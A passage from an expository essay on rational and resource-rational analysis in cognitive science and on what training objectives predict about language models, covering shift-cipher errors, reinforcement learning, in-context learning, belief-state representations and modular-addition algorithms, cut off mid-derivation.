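Anderson and Milson applied this approach to memory in 1989. How likely a person is to need a piece of information again depends on how often and how recently it has come up. An ideal memory would therefore start with the items most likely to be needed, and stop when the expected benefit of searching further no longer justified the effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) report in *Resource-rational analysis* that the model correctly predicted how the frequency, recency and spacing of practice affect the accuracy and speed of recall.

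Rational analysis mostly helps us choose among the functions a system might compute. For memory, it yields a rule for how recall should depend on past use. A brain could follow that rule by keeping its memories in order or by letting each one fade at the right rate. Step 4 doesn't distinguish between these two mechanisms.

### Charging for thought

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, looked for a level of analysis between the computational and the algorithmic. The result was resource-rational analysis, which takes Anderson's third step much more seriously. In simplified notation, the predicted algorithm is

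h* = the h in H with the highest value of E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

H is the set of algorithms the mind's architecture can run, u is the value of the result, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The cost covers the time and mental resources the algorithm uses, which the person could have used for something else.

The idea comes from artificial intelligence, where a program is "bounded-optimal" for a machine if no other program the machine can run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, development and learning have already solved this equation for most everyday decisions and left people with simple rules that work. They don't think people solve it in their heads, which would be harder than the original problem.

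The formula needs two premises that a task analysis doesn't contain: which algorithms the mind can run, and what each one costs.

### How long should a driver think?

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how much thought to give a decision. In one of their examples, a driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. She imagines a few ways the traffic might be today and takes the route that most of them favour. Each imagined scene has a 0.7 probability of favouring the route that is actually faster.

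With one scene, she chooses the faster route 70% of the time. With three, she chooses it if all three scenes favour it or exactly two of them do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With five scenes the figure is 83.7%, and with seven it is 87.4%. (Even numbers can be ignored. If she settles ties with a coin, two scenes are no better than one.) Now let each scene cost her a fixed share of what the right choice is worth. Her average gain, as a share of that prize, is then as follows:

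| Scenes imagined | Chance of choosing the faster route | Gain if each scene costs 0.05 | Gain if each costs 0.03 | Gain if each costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.634 | 0.694 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.587 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.524 | 0.664 | 0.734 |

If the penalty for imagining each scene is 0.05, she does best to imagine one. The best number is three at a penalty of 0.03 and five at 0.02. If the penalty is more than 0.2, she should just guess. Her task is the same in every case, so nobody could predict the number of scenes from the task alone.

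This example makes thinking look more useful than it is in Vul and colleagues' model. In the model, the driver draws scenes from her own beliefs, which give the likelier route a 70% chance of being faster. Even if she imagined infinitely many scenes, she would be wrong on 30% of days. With one scene she is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, and with three she is right about 61% of the time, so the extra scenes add little.

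Vul and colleagues also count time as the only resource that a decision uses. If acting on a decision takes one second and each correct decision pays a dollar, someone who guesses for 100 seconds earns 50 dollars on average. If imagining a scene before each decision takes another second, there is time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would earn only 50 dollars. They find that when a wrong choice loses as much as a right one wins, one sample is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

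The best algorithm depends on which algorithms are available, as well as on the penalty for imagining each scene. Suppose the driver can stop as soon as two scenes agree. She then makes the same choices as if she had always imagined three, but she needs the third scene only 42% of the time, so she imagines 2.42 on average. With a penalty of 0.05 per scene, her net gain is 0.784 − 0.121 = 0.663, which is better than the 0.650 she gets from a single scene. One scene was the best choice only because she had to fix the number in advance. Vul and colleagues tried two flexible stopping rules in their model and found that the average number of samples barely changed. The prediction that people should sample very little is therefore fairly robust, but the prediction of a particular procedure depends on which procedures the theorist included.

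### Computations that take too long

One can say something about how long a computation would take without measuring anything in a brain. Suppose a doctor wants the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms, and there are 60 possible causes, each either present or absent. That gives 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years to check them all. With 70 causes, it would need about 37,000 years.

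Finding the most probable explanation belongs to a class of problems called NP-hard. The conjecture P ≠ NP is widely accepted but unproved. If it is true, no method, even one that avoids checking every combination, can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Problems with no such method are called intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many of the functions derived from rational analysis are intractable. People recognise objects and understand sentences in a second or less, so an intractable function can't accurately describe what they compute.

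Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, two leading defenders of rational analysis, had replied to this worry with Marr's comparison with flight. They argued that people can behave as if they had calculated the best behaviour without calculating it, just as birds fly without calculating aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the mapping from inputs to outputs is itself intractable, whatever process produces it. If people gave the best answer to every input, something in them would be computing that mapping, consciously or not, and no known physical process could do it fast enough.

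If people use a rule of thumb that gives the best answer only some of the time, they compute a different function from the one the theorist described. Approximation often doesn't make the problem tractable, because finding an explanation whose probability is merely close to the highest is also NP-hard. Evolution can't have stored all the answers in advance, because people can understand any number of sentences that nobody has said before.

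Van Rooij and colleagues recommend that theorists keep using rational analysis but check each function for tractability and, if it fails, restrict it to the inputs that people normally meet. As an invented example, suppose the doctor's problem takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the number of possible causes and k is the number that interact with one another. With 1,000 causes of which five interact, it takes 32,000 steps. With 50 that interact, it takes about 10¹⁸. A theorist could then propose that people find the best explanation only when k is small. If so, people should cope with even a large n but fail when k is large, which can be tested.

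A theorist can use tractability to rule out candidate functions before running any experiment, but any tractable function still has many algorithms. For example, insertion sort and merge sort are both tractable algorithms for sorting a list.

### Could evolution have found the best algorithm?

In resource-rational analysis, evolution and learning select the algorithm, so that thinking itself need not be intractable. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this only moves the intractability from thinking to evolution and learning. They make the same objection to massive modularity and to the "adaptive toolbox", the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's proposal that people rely on simple rules of thumb suited to particular circumstances.

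They describe evolution's task as a search. There is a set S of situations, and in each one some actions are better than others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Evolution has to find a mind C, from a given class of possible minds, that meets two conditions:

average quality of C's actions over all the situations in S ≥ v, and cost of C ≤ d

The minimum quality v can be any number above zero, so the minds don't have to be optimal. For the adaptive toolbox and for modularity, the cost plays no role. Rich and colleagues then state precisely what each theory allows:

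| Type of mind | Main assumption | Finding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive toolbox | One set of quick rules, which together ignore nearly all the available information | Intractable |
| Massive modularity | Several modules, each ignoring nearly all the information, with at most one module for every three situations | Intractable |
| Resource-rational | One decision procedure, with a cost that differs from mind to mind | Intractable |
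| Classical | One procedure that always picks the action with the highest expected value | Tractable |

The limit on the number of modules excludes minds that are really just long lists of situations with an answer for each.

The proofs translate a problem known to be hard into evolution's search. Suppose a teacher has a list of trios of pupils who work well together, and she wants to divide the whole class into trios from the list, with every pupil in exactly one. This problem is NP-hard. Rich and colleagues show how to turn any case of it quickly into a case of evolution's search. A fast method for the search would therefore also give a fast method for the teacher's problem, so if no fast method exists for her problem, none exists for the search.

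The classical mind is easy to find because it needs only a short program that lists the possible actions, works out the value of each, and takes the best. But that program is far too slow for an animal to run. Either the animal or the process that designed it has to do the hard work.

One might object that evolution is a matter of chance and has no goal. Rich and colleagues agree, but they hold that random search is subject to the same limits. (This relies on another conjecture that most computer scientists accept.)

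The theorems show that no procedure reliably finds a good mind for *every* possible set of situations in a reasonable time. Evolution had to deal with only one world, which may have been an easy case, and Rich and colleagues suspect that our world is "friendly" in this way. Selection also didn't have to produce a mind of any minimum quality, because a variant spreads if it does better than its rivals, as the indiscriminate helper of relatives did when no better variant was available. So the theorems don't rule out a modular or resource-rational mind. They also don't apply when evolutionary psychologists call a mechanism modular merely because it has a specialised function, since Rich and colleagues assume that each module ignores most of the available information.

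They do undermine an inference that resource-rational analysis needs, namely that people use the best available algorithm because evolution has had a long time to find it. Lieder and Griffiths largely accept this. They write that the mechanisms of adaptation are limited too, so we shouldn't expect people's rules of thumb to be perfectly resource-rational.

### Can a theorist choose the costs to fit the data?

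Love's complaint about adjustable assumptions applies to rational analysis too. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis similarly criticized models that treat the mind as reasoning by Bayes' rule, in which the theorist can also choose people's prior beliefs. Resource-rational analysis connects its models to the algorithmic level, as Love and Matt Jones had urged in 2011, but it adds assumptions about the time and other resources that computation uses, which the theorist can choose too.

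If the driver imagines three scenes when a dollar is at stake, the theorist can infer that each scene costs her between 2.6 and 4.2 cents. If she imagines five, each must cost between 1.9 and 2.6 cents. Every odd number of scenes is optimal at some cost, so her behaviour in this one situation can't count against the theory.

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". People save time in one model, memory in another and attention in a third. Bates and his colleagues think this invites "just-so" theorising, and would use the same single limit in every model, a limit on how much information a mental representation can carry.

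Lieder and Griffiths warn that the freedom to revise assumptions about costs can produce good explanations, but also models that merely fit the data they were built for. They recommend measuring the costs separately, for example by testing how many items a person can hold in memory or how fast a neuron can fire. When this isn't possible, they would judge a model by whether it predicts behaviour it wasn't designed to explain.

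The driver can be tested this way too. Suppose three scenes were best for a prize of one dollar. If the prize rises to two dollars and imagining a scene takes the same effort, she should now imagine at least five. If she still stops at three, the model is wrong. There is some evidence of this kind. A person who takes one sample per decision will choose the better of two options only as often as a sample favours it. People often choose in roughly this way, and they pick the better option more often as more money is at stake.

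A stronger example comes from a method that Lieder and colleagues developed in 2017 for deriving algorithms automatically. In the task, people choose among several bets. Each bet's payoff depends on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and the payoffs stay hidden until the person clicks on them. When the stakes were low and one colour was much likelier than the others, the method produced a rule that nobody had described before. The rule is to look only at what each bet pays for the likeliest colour and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this rule specifically in the kind of problem for which it is optimal. This is a very strong case of predicting an algorithm from a function and a set of costs, because the derivation came before the data and the clicks recorded what information people looked at as well as what they chose.

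But the task was also unusually favourable, because the experimenters had designed the environment and knew all the options and probabilities. Researchers in most of psychology lack this control and knowledge, and Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that theorists often still have to estimate the costs by fitting the model to behaviour. This can make resource-rational models hard to refute in practice.

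### What time, errors and history add

Timing can distinguish algorithms that lead to the same choices, as it can with methods of adding or sorting. The driver who always imagines three scenes chooses the same routes as the one who stops when two agree, but only the second driver's decision time varies. She decides quickly when her first two scenes agree, and she is then right 0.49 / 0.58 = 84% of the time. When they disagree, the third scene decides and she is right only 70% of the time, so her slow decisions should be wrong more often than her quick ones. Using this evidence requires the assumption that imagining a scene takes about the same time whatever the scene contains.

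Errors are also informative because an average over many people can hide how each of them thinks. Vul and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. The answers of more than 100 individuals looked as if each person had picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout. Different people picked different rules, and more probable rules were more popular. As a result, the proportion of people who put each new object in the first category almost perfectly matched a model of an ideal reasoner, which weighs every possible rule by its probability. The group average alone could therefore suggest that each person weighs every rule.

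Mozer, Pashler and Homaei found something similar in people's guesses about everyday quantities, such as how long a cake will be in the oven. Their simple rule of thumb approximates the ideal predictions even though each person has only a sample of the relevant facts. They consider an account in which people use about two samples qualitatively different from the ideal one, whereas Vul and colleagues consider it a sensible way to approximate the ideal. Both sides agree that individuals use very little information, but they disagree about which function to attribute to them.

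Evolutionary history mainly helps to specify the goals and the environment, Anderson's first two steps. For example, mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far more harmful than confusing two edible mushrooms, so a good perceptual system should make the first distinction more reliably. History can also explain why people fall short of the optimum. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks many mental shortcuts are clumsy leftovers from earlier stages of evolution. If he is right about some of them, calculating the best algorithm would not predict those shortcuts.

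The history needed to predict an algorithm may also be quite short. Lieder and Griffiths report that people choose strategies more resource-rationally as they learn about a new environment. If their choices depend heavily on this learning, a theorist who models only the Pleistocene environment may predict the wrong algorithm for someone who has practised a task for an hour.

Even with the right goals, environment and penalties, several algorithms may do almost equally well. With a penalty of 0.02 for each scene, for example, the driver's net gain is 0.737 from five scenes and 0.734 from seven, so selection and learning would favor five only weakly. Lieder and Griffiths note that adaptation need not lead to the best mechanism in such cases. In one planning study they describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, but their steps agreed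 with those of the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time.

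## What does a training loss predict about a network?

The people who train a network know its loss exactly and can read its weights. They can also repeat the training, whereas nobody can run evolution again to see whether it would produce the same mind. If knowing a function can ever tell us the mechanism, it should do so here. (In practice, companies often keep the weights and data of their best models secret, so outsiders have only behaviour to go on.)

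In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose studying language models at Marr's three levels. They start from the training objective because it is the best-understood part of these systems. For the algorithmic level, they borrow methods from psychology, such as looking for patterns in errors. For the implementation level, they borrow from neuroscience, recording the activity of artificial neurons and then changing it to see the effect.

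Ku and colleagues use "computational level" to mean a problem and its ideal solution, the later sense of the term that Love criticised. A language model has more than one candidate for the ideal. One is to follow probability theory, which requires, for example, that the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't add up to 1. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, systematically violates rules of this kind in much the same way as people do. Another candidate is to predict what people write, which is mainly how GPT-4 was trained, and a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce human mistakes. An explanation of a network based on its loss has to start with the ideal that the loss rewards, even if users would prefer another.

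### What the loss rewards

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss for that prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token in a given context, and q the model's. The expected loss, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

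−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The part without q is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the next token is, and no model can reduce it. The other part is the divergence of the model from the data. It can't be negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and therefore

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence. It reaches zero only when q equals p for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

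Suppose that after some context, people write "letter" 75% of the time and "book" 25% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, three models would do as follows:

| Model's probability for "letter" | Expected loss | Part due to divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0 |
| 99% | 1.672 | 0.861 |

The training loss is lowest when a model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, including the frequencies of unlikely words. A model that gives the likelier of two words a probability close to 1 can therefore have a higher loss than a model that gives both words equal probability.

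The derivation identifies exactly which function an ideal network would compute, at least for contexts that occur in the data, but it doesn't show how close a particular network will get. We can't work this out even from the final loss, because nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, or therefore how much of the loss is divergence.

This is one reason language models keep surprising their developers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that researchers fail to predict many of the models' abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture. One of their examples is the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In one version, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-4 solved about as many specially written tasks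 of this type as six-year-olds do. But GPT-3.5, an earlier model, often passed the standard version and then failed when the story made the bag transparent.

A perfect predictor of stories would have to track what the characters can see. A network that had only learned how stories usually go would predict most of them nearly as well. Both would have a low loss, so we can't tell from the loss which one training will produce.

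### From the loss to the errors

One can still try to predict where a network will fall short. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses Anderson's description of a problem as a goal, an environment and a set of computational limits. For a language model, the goal is next-word prediction (also called autoregression), the environment is text from the Internet, and the limits are those of the transformer. An earlier version, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), compares this approach with research on birds. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so one would expect them to remember places better than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds, and they do.

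McCoy and colleagues apply this reasoning to tasks that don't look like predicting text. In a shift cipher, one replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". A model that decodes a message has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

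Suppose the original message was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" in that position. A perfect decoder sets P(input | output) to zero for "own", because "own" can't turn into "bjy", so it doesn't matter how common the word is. A decoder that gives "own" a 1% chance of turning into "bjy" will favour "own" by about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to 1, while one that gives it a chance of one in 10,000 will favour "owl" by about 10 to 1.

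McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a language model would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on a deterministic task. They also predicted more mistakes on rare tasks, for which the model has had less training. In a footnote, they say they are working at Marr's computational level and don't claim that a model calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule.

Both predictions held for the models of 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages encoded with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. It did answer "own" in the example above. Ku and colleagues also report that it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters, but 17% of the time when there were 29. This is presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

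To test performance on rare tasks, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by the same number of places, from 1 to 25. The most common shifts on the Internet are 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used 3, and members of online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with these shifts and less than 3% with any other shift. When it failed, it often produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the beginning of Hamlet's soliloquy.

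Two comparisons make it less likely that the rare tasks were simply harder. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention far less often. With numbers, where people mention both orders about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%. The second comparison uses a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Two such shifts add up to the full alphabet of 26 letters, so encoding and decoding are the same function. Yet with ordinary English sentences, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly and encoded only 21%, where the correct output is gibberish and therefore improbable text.

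### How much do the errors tell us?

The method succeeded here, because hardly anyone who thought of GPT-4 as a general problem solver would have expected it to count 30 letters more accurately than 29. But McCoy and colleagues could not have predicted this from the minimum of the loss alone, because a network that reached the minimum would have learned the cipher, and the probability of the message would hardly matter. They also had to assume that the network had learned the task imperfectly.

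The score for 30 letters may also overstate how well GPT-4 counts. A model that outputs "30" for any list of about that length will be right on every list of 30 letters, even if it can't count. That would still confirm the bias that McCoy and colleagues predicted, but it wouldn't show that GPT-4 counts well when the number is common.

The tests also do not isolate next-word prediction as the cause. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the probabilities of text would probably favour probable answers, and that anything that learns from examples would probably do better on common tasks. People show some of these effects too.

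The errors do give some evidence about the algorithm. The obvious way to decode a shift cipher is to move each letter back by the stated number of places, which works equally well for any shift and any message. GPT-4 managed a shift of 13 but failed at 12, so it can't have been using this procedure reliably, though the errors don't show which procedure it used instead. Anthropic's Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, though it still did best at 13. Both models were trained mainly to predict the next word, so the loss didn't determine even whether a model would learn a general method.

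### What reinforcement learning changes

After training a model to predict the next word, companies now also train it by reinforcement, in which the model produces answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI used this method to train o1, released in September 2024, to work through a problem step by step before answering.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than the older models, especially on rare tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It scored about equally well on both tasks in several pairs of common and rare tasks, partly because both were easy for it. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical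 order than at reverse order.

OpenAI didn't show users o1's reasoning but did report how many tokens it used, which is rather like a reaction time. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, it was right 100% of the time, and with the second letters it was right 99.9% of the time. Using the second letters is the rarer task and took far more tokens, so it was still harder for o1 although its accuracy was almost the same.

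Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on the much stronger reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown. In a related experiment, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model without o1's training in reasoning, on a shift of 12. In the best of three set-ups, it got only 36% of the texts exactly right. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to isolate a model's own preference for some shifts over others. It presents strings of random letters as if they were enciphered text, with the 26 shifts from 0 to 25 as the possible answers. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

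One can see why reinforcement might weaken the effect of probability without removing it. If only the reward counted, the best model would always give the answer with the highest reward, however odd it was as text. But many versions of the method also penalise the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with. If π₀ is the model before this training, r the reward for an answer, and β the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are

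π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r/β)

The old probability is still a factor, so a right answer that was less likely before training is still less likely after it. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.25, so training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁴, or about 55. If the model gave the right answer 50% of the time before training, it will now give it 98% of the time. If it gave the right answer 8% of the time because the answer was improbable text, it will now give it 83% of the time.

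Even without a penalty, the starting probabilities affect what the model can learn, because it can be rewarded only for answers it produces. If it gives the right answer on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of giving it at least once in 100 attempts.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could arise when o1 writes out its reasoning, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to show whether either explanation applies. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation that shaped the system. For a current model, then, one needs to know the rewards used in later training and how much that training changed the model, as well as the fact that the company trained it to predict text. Companies seldom describe the rewards in detail.

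### When does a network memorise?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give a rational analysis of it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, one of the Bayesian studies that Ku and colleagues cite. They trained transformers on artificial data generated by a mixture of tasks and asked which of two strategies a network would follow.

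Coins make a simple example. Suppose each training sequence records the flips of one coin from a box, and the box contains two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. A network that has memorised the box will say, after eight heads in a row, that the next flip has an 80% chance of being heads. A network with a general strategy, which treats every possible bias as equally likely, will use the formula

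(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

and say 90%. The memorising strategy gives the true probabilities for this box, so it has the lower loss. From the loss alone, one would predict that every network memorises.

Networks trained on many different tasks often begin with the general strategy and change to memorising later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by adding a cost for complexity. To memorise a box of 1,000 coins a network has to store 1,000 biases, while the general formula stays the same whatever is in the box. In simplified form, their account is

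log odds of memorising over generalising = N × (advantage in loss) − (extra complexity)

where N is the amount of training. Early on, N is small and complexity decides the matter. Later the advantage in loss adds up and the network changes over. Suppose that doubling the number of coins doubles the extra complexity and halves the advantage in loss, because with more coins the box looks more like the general case. Then N has to be four times as large before the network memorises. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time before the change grew faster than the number of tasks.

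They treat a network's output as an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds. This average matched the transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training, and they didn't need to look at the networks' weights. The prediction is much more detailed than the one McCoy and colleagues made about GPT-4, although these networks were small and the researchers knew exactly where the data came from.

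The added penalty for complexity raises the same worry as the penalties in resource-rational analysis, because a strategy's complexity depends on the language used to describe it, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted some constants to the networks' behaviour. The two strategies also describe which function a network computes, not how it computes it. A network that "memorises" gives the answers one would get by storing every coin, but it could arrive at them without anything like a list.

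### What must a network keep track of?

It is also possible to ask what information a network needs in order to predict well. Statisticians call a summary of the past predictively sufficient if nothing else about the past would improve one's predictions:

P(future | past) = P(future | summary of the past)

The number of heads and the number of tails are a sufficient summary of a series of flips of a single coin, and the order of the flips makes no difference. Ku and colleagues note that for some kinds of data, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the possible sources of the data are also a sufficient summary.

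If two input histories require different predictions, a network with the lowest possible loss must be in a different state after each, or it would make the same prediction both times. This is a solvability test for internal states, and it excludes any network that discards the difference between the histories. The test doesn't show in what form the network stores this information.

Shai and colleagues studied the form of a transformer's internal representations in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained the transformer on data from Mess3, a simple process with three hidden states and three symbols. With invented numbers, a similar process could be a machine that is always in state A, B or C. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. It then prints its state's name with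 probability 0.8 or each of the other two letters with probability 0.1.

An observer who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state but can work out how probable each one is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. At the start they are 1/3 each. After the letter A they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the next letter is B, the calculation has two steps:

1. The machine may have moved, so the probabilities become 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17.
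2. Multiplying by the chance of printing B in each state gives 0.066, 0.136 and 0.017. Dividing by their total, 0.219, gives 0.30, 0.62 and 0.08.

If the letters had come in the order B, A, the result would have been 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. The result here therefore depends on the order of the letters, not just on their counts.

Each belief state is three numbers that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues recorded the activity in the transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They looked for a linear projection of this activity onto a plane that would show the triangle. They found one after the final layer, and the projected points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern was clearer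 when the network's loss was lower.

A network that outputs the right probabilities for a process like Mess3 must contain the belief state in some form, because the belief can be worked out from those probabilities. In the invented example, the probability that the next letter is A is always 0.49 times the belief in state A, plus 0.17. After a single A, the belief is 0.8, so the probability is 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.17 = 0.562. Anyone who knows the probability can solve for the belief. Shai and colleagues found that the network represents the belief state in a simple form.

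Shai and colleagues' other main case, which is more informative, is a process that produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't affect the odds for the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it does matter for the third. An observer who has seen 0 and one who has seen 1 therefore have different belief states but make the same prediction for the next token. A transformer could ignore the difference at this point, because it can look back at earlier tokens when it needs them. Shai and colleagues found that the network represented the difference anyway, spread over several layers. The network doesn't need this representation to minimize the loss for a single prediction, so the result is a discovery about what training produces.

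Finding information in a network doesn't show what the network does with it. As Ku and colleagues say of such methods in general, a correlation between internal activity and some quantity doesn't show that the activity causes the behaviour. To show that, one has to change the activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. Even a network that uses its belief state might recalculate it from all the letters each time instead of following the two steps above.

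Later work on the same family of processes makes this a real possibility. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues argue that a transformer can't update its belief one letter after another, because each layer handles all the earlier letters in parallel. They changed the equations for ideal prediction to allow for this. The new equations predicted in detail which earlier letters a one-layer network would attend to and what pattern its internal activity would form, which differs from the ideal fractal. In larger networks, later layers brought this pattern closer to the ideal. The researchers predicted much of the procedure in advance, but they needed to know the architecture as well as the loss, and they needed a data source simple enough to write down completely.

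## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Researchers can train hundreds of small networks on one task and then look inside each of them. This lets them test, at least for networks, something like Cosmides and Tooby's claim that very few programs can solve a given problem. The best-studied task is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which

8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12)

Addition modulo 12 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Most experiments replace 12 with a larger number p, such as 59 or 113. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c from 0 to p − 1. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

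The networks that researchers have managed to explain don't add numbers modulo p the way a programmer probably would, by adding the two numbers and subtracting p if the total is p or more.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out the algorithm from the weights and activity inside them. The transformers had turned addition into rotation around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the Clock. On an ordinary clock face it has three steps:

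1. Put each number on a circle, 30 degrees after the one before. This puts 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Read off the number at 60°, which is 2.

A network stores a point as two coordinates, so it can add angles with the formulas

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The number 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0), so the result is (0.5, 0.87), the position of 2. The formulas require multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other. A transformer can do this through attention, the part of the network that sets how much each input contributes to the next step.

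With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart. If the right answer scores 1, the next one scores 0.998. The networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies. On a circle with frequency k, every number sits at k times its usual angle. With frequency 5 on the clock face, for example, 8 is at 120° and 6 is at 180°. They add up to 300°, and 2 is at 300° as well. The score of an answer c is then a sum over the circles:

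score of c = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores low on another.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing particular frequencies from the network. They also tracked training, during which the networks first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the circular mechanism, and only afterwards lost the memorised answers. A single network can therefore contain two different algorithms for the same sums while it trains.

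### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues asked whether other networks would also learn the Clock. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with attention fixed so that it always mixed the two inputs in the same proportions. The networks with fixed attention also learned to add perfectly, but by a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two inputs' positions on the circle. For 8 and 6, this is the average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), which is (−0.75, −0.43), a point inside the circle in the direction 210°. The pairs 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 5 + 9 also give the answer 2, and their midpoints all lie on the same line through the centre, running from 30° to 210°. Each of the twelve answers has its own line. Dividing the disc according to the nearest line gives 24 slices, two opposite ones for each answer.

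To get from the slice to the answer, the network has to double the angle from 210° to 420°, which is the same as 60°. It can do this without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. For the point (−0.75, −0.43), the difference between the absolute values is 0.32. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61. The resulting point, (0.32, 0.61), lies at about 63°, and the nearest number is 2. A network needs only two artificial neurons of the usual kind to compute an absolute value. These neurons pass on a positive total and output zero for a negative one.

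The average has another property that the Clock's result lacks. If x and y are the angles of a and b, then

(cos x + cos y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) × cos((x + y)/2)

(sin x + sin y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) × sin((x + y)/2)

The last factors in the two lines are the coordinates of a point on the circle, so the distance of the average from the centre is the size of the other factor. Since x = 2πa/p and y = 2πb/p, this distance is

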